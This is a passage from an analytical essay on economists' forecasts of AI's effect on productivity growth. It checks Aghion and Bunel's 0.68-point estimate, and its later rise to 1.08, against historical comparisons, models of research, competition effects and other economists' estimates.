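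The baseline for savings is at the very top of its range, the baseline for exposure is close to the top, and only the profitable share is near the middle. Using the midpoint of every range gives 0.43 points a year. If every value within each range were equally likely and the inputs varied independently, the average result would also be 0.43, and the true median would be slightly lower. This is below the midpoint of the results because the highest result, 1.24, requires all three inputs to be at their maximum at once.

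The newer evidence gives a similar result. Exposure of 40 per cent, a profitable share of 50 per cent and savings of 30 per cent give 0.34 points a year, half of the note's baseline and about five times Acemoglu's estimate. Better AI could raise all three inputs by 2034. If exposure rose to 50 per cent, the profitable share to 60 and savings to 40, the result would be 0.68 points, equal to the baseline. The baseline is therefore possible, but only if AI becomes more useful than the note's own sources showed it to be.

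### Do the two methods agree?

The note's baseline falls within the historical range of 0.8 to 1.3 points when converted from TFP to labour productivity. If capital grows in step with output, the baseline of 0.68 points of TFP growth corresponds to about 1.1 points of labour productivity growth (0.68 divided by a labour share of 0.6).

But the agreement is weak evidence that either number is right. Converted in the same way, the formula's full range is 0.1 to 2.1 points of labour productivity, so the note's inputs could have matched almost any historical estimate. Aghion and Bunel also knew the historical range before they chose a baseline, because the Commission had published it three months earlier. The second method therefore wasn't an independent test of the first, even if they didn't aim for a match.

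The two methods should also give different answers, because only the historical one includes the effects of new products and reorganised firms. If task savings alone were worth 1.1 points, AI's total effect should be larger. The lower figure of 0.34 fits this reasoning better. It corresponds to a little under 0.6 points of labour productivity, which leaves between 0.2 and 0.7 points for the effects the formula omits.

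The survey of executives gives some idea of how large those other effects are. According to Imas, the answers implied that AI raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8 per cent in finance and high-skill services, and by about 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives expected the gains to roughly double in 2026. Even the lower figure for 2025 is more than twice the 0.12 to 0.16 points a year that Acemoglu's estimate implies for labour productivity. However, the survey relies on firms' own reports, and one or two years can't establish a ten-year average. The gains came mainly from new products and from reaching customers more effectively, and much less from lower costs. If that is typical, the formula misses most of AI's benefit to these firms, whatever its inputs.

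## New ideas, competition and later estimates

Aghion and Bunel name two effects that they did not measure and left to future research. AI may help people produce new ideas, which would make their estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year too low, and large technology firms may keep newcomers out of the market, which would make it too high. Aghion has since estimated the first effect, and by September 2026 his total estimate had risen to 1.08 percentage points a year.

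### How AI could speed up the search for ideas

The boost to productivity growth from using AI to produce goods and services ends once firms have adopted it. Better research tools can keep producing gains, because each year researchers find new products and methods they would otherwise have missed. Aghion and Bunel compare AI with calculus, which let physicists work out the movements of planets and projectiles, and with better glass polishing, which led to the discovery of germs. They conclude that AI's effect on research raises the growth rate permanently.

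For the theory they cite Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter that treats research as a set of tasks, some of which machines can take over. In its simplest form, the model gives

growth rate of ideas = effective research ÷ (stock of ideas)^(1 − φ)

Effective research is the number of researchers multiplied by a factor that rises as machines do more of the researchers' work. The parameter φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for new knowledge. If φ is 1, a constant amount of effective research produces constant growth. If φ is below 1, growth slows unless effective research keeps increasing.

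Whether the effect is permanent therefore depends on φ. If φ is 1, a single round of automation in research raises growth permanently. If φ is below 1, growth eventually returns to its old rate, and only continuing automation can keep it higher. Aghion, Jones and Jones cite evidence that innovation has been getting harder, which suggests that φ is low. The claim of a permanent effect thus depends on a condition that Aghion and Bunel don't mention.

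Whether AI raises growth permanently or only temporarily hardly matters for a ten-year forecast, because growth can take decades to return to its old rate. Suppose new ideas raise productivity by 1 per cent a year in a country where the number of researchers grows by 2 per cent a year, which implies that φ is −1. If AI suddenly made research 40 per cent more effective, productivity growth would jump to 1.4 per cent. It would still be about 1.3 per cent ten years after the jump, and would take 27 years from the jump to fall to 1.2 per cent.

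The speed of the improvement matters far more. If AI made the same country's research 0.8 per cent more effective each year, indefinitely, growth would also eventually approach 1.4 per cent, but it would reach only about 1.1 per cent after ten years. Aghion and Bunel call the timing of these effects highly uncertain. They give the example of GNoME, an AI system that suggests new materials, which still have to be tested in experiments.

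### The tasks that hold growth back

Suppose AI takes over 15 per cent of the tasks in a research project and does them at almost no cost. Researchers have about 18 per cent more time for each remaining task. If the project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, it can speed up by at most 18 per cent, however good AI becomes at its tasks. If researchers can partly substitute the automated tasks for the others, for example by running more simulations and fewer experiments, the gain could be close to 40 per cent. A large gain in research depends mainly on how many of the tasks AI can do.

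Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of GDP because their prices fall, while spending shifts to industries that improve slowly. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Computers perform arithmetic about a hundred billion times faster than they did during the Second World War, but economic growth hasn't accelerated. Power stations have improved only modestly over the same period, and the laws of thermodynamics limit further improvement.

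If AI could do every research task, humans would no longer limit research, and if φ were also above zero, the model's output would become infinite within a finite time. Aghion, Jones and Jones give several reasons to doubt this. One is that good ideas may run out, because AI might be better at finding ideas but wouldn't change which ideas there are to find.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimated the effect of the bottlenecks on growth. They fitted a model to the American economy's history of automation, then simulated machines gradually taking over tasks in both production and research. Growth eventually rises to at least 5 per cent a year in every version they consider, but very slowly. Output is only 4 per cent higher after twenty years than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19 per cent higher after forty. This adds about 0.2 percentage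 points to annual growth in the first twenty years and 0.7 in the next twenty. Jones and Tonetti stress that the numbers are very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in the past.

The 4 per cent figure also measures something different from Aghion and Bunel's estimate. Jones and Tonetti find that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American businesses would have had essentially no TFP growth up to 2023. Past growth already depended on continual new automation, and AI may partly be a continuation of that process. If so, AI could contribute 0.68 percentage points a year to growth while the growth rate itself rose by much less.

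In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask what sort of invention AI is. The light bulb raised productivity growth until every workplace had one. The electric dynamo had a longer effect because it kept improving and led to further inventions, such as new factory layouts. The microscope made research itself more productive. They find that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, based on its spread and on evidence such as patents and its use in research. This supports Aghion's view that AI affects productivity growth through a second channel, but they don't estimate the size of that channel, and they expect firms to take a long time to integrate the technology.

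### Would dominant firms keep newcomers out?

In Aghion's theory of growth, firms innovate because a successful product earns them temporary monopoly profits. They can then use those profits to keep the next innovator out of the market. *The Economics of Creative Destruction*, the slides of Aghion's Nobel lecture, presents this contradiction as central to the theory (Aghion, 2025).

Aghion and Bunel use this idea to explain why America's computing boom ended, drawing on a 2023 paper that Aghion wrote with Antonin Bergeaud, Timo Boppart, Peter Klenow and Huiyu Li. Information technology helped a few very successful firms expand, which raised productivity between 1995 and 2005. But lax competition policy let Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft grow until they controlled entire sectors, which discouraged innovative firms from entering. According to Ziniu News' *诺奖得主阿吉翁外滩演讲* (2026),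 Aghion said in a speech in Shanghai in September 2026 that concentration kept rising during the boom, the entry rate of new firms began to fall around 2000, and productivity growth then dropped.

Large technology firms took years to become dominant in computing but are dominant in AI from the start, so Aghion and Bunel expect they could block newcomers immediately. The two economists are mainly concerned about access to data and computing power. In Shanghai, Aghion pointed to cloud computing, where Amazon, Google and Microsoft lead, and to the equally concentrated market for graphics processors.

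The order of events fits this account but doesn't prove it. Aghion and Bunel mention two rival explanations for the slowdown. Official statistics may have missed some of the gains, and digital products may mostly have improved people's entertainment. Their historical method suggests a third explanation, that American firms had finished adopting computers, which would have slowed growth even with healthy competition. Several of these causes could have contributed, and Aghion and Bunel don't estimate how much each did.

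Newcomers have also done better in AI than the argument would suggest. Baily and colleagues track public interest through downloads of four apps (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Perplexity), none of which comes from the five giants. Their makers still need computing power, so the worry about suppliers remains. Aghion, Jones and Jones note that control of data can be a barrier to entry, but that it didn't stop Facebook from building a new network after Google.

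More competition can either encourage or discourage innovation. Aghion, Jones and Jones describe how it pushes firms at the technological frontier to innovate to get ahead of their rivals, but discourages firms further behind, which have less to gain from catching up. AI may strengthen both effects by making products easier to copy. They expect the encouraging effect to be stronger in advanced economies where competition is initially weak, which is the case Aghion has in mind.

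Some evidence suggests that AI could widen the gap between firms. Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel report in a 2025 article, *Philippe Aghion and colleagues see great potential for AI to boost productivity*, that French firms that adopted AI were much larger and more productive than those that didn't. Their data cover 2018 to 2020, before chatbots made AI cheap for small firms to try. This evidence doesn't establish how much to subtract from the 0.68 estimate.

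### How 0.68 became 1.08

The 2025 article calls the 0.68 estimate a lower bound because it leaves out new ideas, and the note had already said that one could see it that way. But the article also says that the estimate leaves out obstacles such as weak competition. The estimate is a lower bound only if the gain from new ideas is larger than the loss from those obstacles, which nobody has shown.

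In his 2026 speeches, Aghion began adding a figure for new ideas. At an investment forum on 12 June, he predicted 0.7 points a year for ten years from automating production, plus 0.3 to 0.4 points "forever" (Lin, *Nobel Laureate Aghion steps into the ring*, 2026). Four days later in Barcelona, he spoke of more than one point in total, with 0.3 points a year continuing beyond the first decade (Ara, *The Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion assures that AI will bring one percentage*, 2026). By September, in Shanghai, the figure for ideas was at least 0.4 points a year, which brings the total to at least 1.08 when added to 0.68 (Caixin, *Tech Monopolies Could Blunt AI’s Economic Gains, Warns Nobel Laureate Aghion*, 2026).

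No known source shows how the ideas figure was derived. Lin, Ara and Ziniu News give only the result, and the Nobel slides conclude that AI has "considerable growth and employment creation potential" but do not quantify it. If Aghion has published a calculation, it is most likely in the full text of his lecture, *Nobel Lecture* (Aghion, 2026), which the *American Economic Review* printed in July.

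*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the best available check on Aghion's figure, gives a much smaller one. It models the effect of AI on research up to 2030 in three scenarios. Even in the most extreme, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 per cent in total, or less than 0.17 points a year over six years. In the model, physical tasks hold research back and new ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek, Jones and colleagues consider the result a likely lower bound, because the model omits some of the ways in which better research would speed up automation itself. Aghion's figure also covers ten years rather than six, which gives the effect longer to build. Still, 0.4 points a year from the beginning would require research to improve much faster than they find.

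The historical comparison also does not support the larger total. If 1.08 points refers to TFP and capital grows in step with output, it corresponds to about 1.8 points of labour productivity, well above the 1.3 points from electricity and more than twice the 0.8 from computing. Those figures already include the new inventions that electricity and computing made possible, so they can't confirm an estimate that adds a separate term for ideas. AI may prove more important than either technology, since neither could do research tasks on anything like the same scale, but that argument needs evidence about research.

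### Estimates by other economists

Other researchers have included some of what the note omits. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) estimate that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to American TFP growth over ten years. Aghion and Bunel multiply averages for the whole economy, while Filippucci and colleagues project gains for 65 industries separately and then model how the industries affect one another. This lets them include Baumol's effect, in which spending shifts towards the industries whose productivity improves least. They project the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in manual work. Their earlier working paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, had a main range of 0.25 to 0.6 points for TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 is slightly above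 the TFP range.

Korinek and colleagues use a formula very similar to Acemoglu's but vary how quickly AI improves and spreads. They also model where displaced workers go, how fast firms can add capital and the share of national income that goes to wages. The MIT Stone Center has converted their results into annual rates of TFP growth.

| Estimate | Measure | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
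| Aghion and Bunel, baseline | TFP | Ten years | 0.68 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | TFP | Ten years | Up to 0.9 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | TFP | Six years to 2030 | 0.12 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | TFP | Six years to 2030 | 0.51 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | TFP | Six years to 2030 | 2.10 |

The modest scenario gives almost the same total gain as Acemoglu's estimate, 0.7 per cent, but over six years instead of ten. This accounts for most of the difference between its annual figure of 0.12 and his 0.07. Korinek and colleagues compare the note's forecast to their substantial scenario. In their extreme scenario, GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They work for a part of Anthropic, a company that sells AI, though anyone can change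 the scenarios' inputs.

Their results also help to settle whether the simple formula fails for large changes because the remaining tasks become bottlenecks. In the extreme scenario, multiplying the four inputs gives a TFP gain of 14.4 per cent, and the full model, in which tasks depend on one another, gives 13.4 per cent. The difference is small even there, so bottlenecks in production are unlikely to matter much for an estimate of 6.8 per cent, which depends far more on the choice of inputs.

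Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) study past growth. They treat AI as a new method of innovation as well as a tool for production, and separate the firms that develop software and other knowledge from those that use it. They find that software and software research contributed half of American labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2024, or about 1 point of the 2 per cent a year, and half of the 1.2-point acceleration since 2012–2017. They conclude that AI is already affecting the official figures. But AI is only part of software, and ChatGPT didn't exist for most of those years, so their 1 point is better read as a measure of how much software in general can contribute.

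Economists and other forecasters expect something in between. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each of five groups, including academic economists and employees of AI companies, expects American GDP to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, compared with 2.0 per cent in typical medium-term forecasts. If AI accounted for the whole difference and hours worked didn't change, it would add half a percentage point a year to labour productivity growth, or about 0.3 points to TFP growth.

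### What the statistics can show so far

American labour productivity grew at an annualised rate of 1.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. That is slightly below its average since 1947, so the headline figure shows no boom. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of firms working their staff and machines harder. On that measure, productivity grew by only 0.2 per cent over the year. The two figures cover different periods, but the 1.6-point gap between them is a reason for caution, because it is larger than the difference between Acemoglu's estimate and the note's, even after both are converted to labour productivity.

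Spending on AI is easier to see than its effect on productivity. The French statistics office, INSEE (2026), estimated that computer equipment and software contributed 0.6 percentage points to American growth in 2025, up from 0.2 in 2024. The increase resembles the late 1990s, but the figure measures investment. Building and installing the equipment adds to GDP whether or not anyone later works faster because of it.

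Even a clear acceleration in productivity growth would be hard to attribute to AI. Bontadini and colleagues' figures imply that American labour productivity growth rose from 0.8 per cent a year in 2012–2017 to 2 per cent in 2017–2024, and much of the later period came before chatbots became widespread. A rise of that size today would look like confirmation of Aghion's forecast. If growth didn't accelerate, that wouldn't refute the forecast, since AI could be offsetting a slowdown elsewhere, and in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios almost all of the divergence comes after 2027.

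Converted in this way, the note's baseline and Acemoglu's estimate differ by about 1 percentage point of labour productivity growth a year. If growth varies by 1.5 points from year to year for other reasons, a rough calculation suggests that economists would need about nine years of data before the difference was twice its standard error, even if they knew exactly what growth would have been without AI. In France the effect would probably appear later still, since Aghion says that Europe lags behind in adopting AI.

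Comparing industries could show sooner whether AI is raising productivity, as it did for computing. If it is, productivity growth should pick up most in the knowledge-intensive services where Filippucci and colleagues expect the largest gains, and least in manual work.
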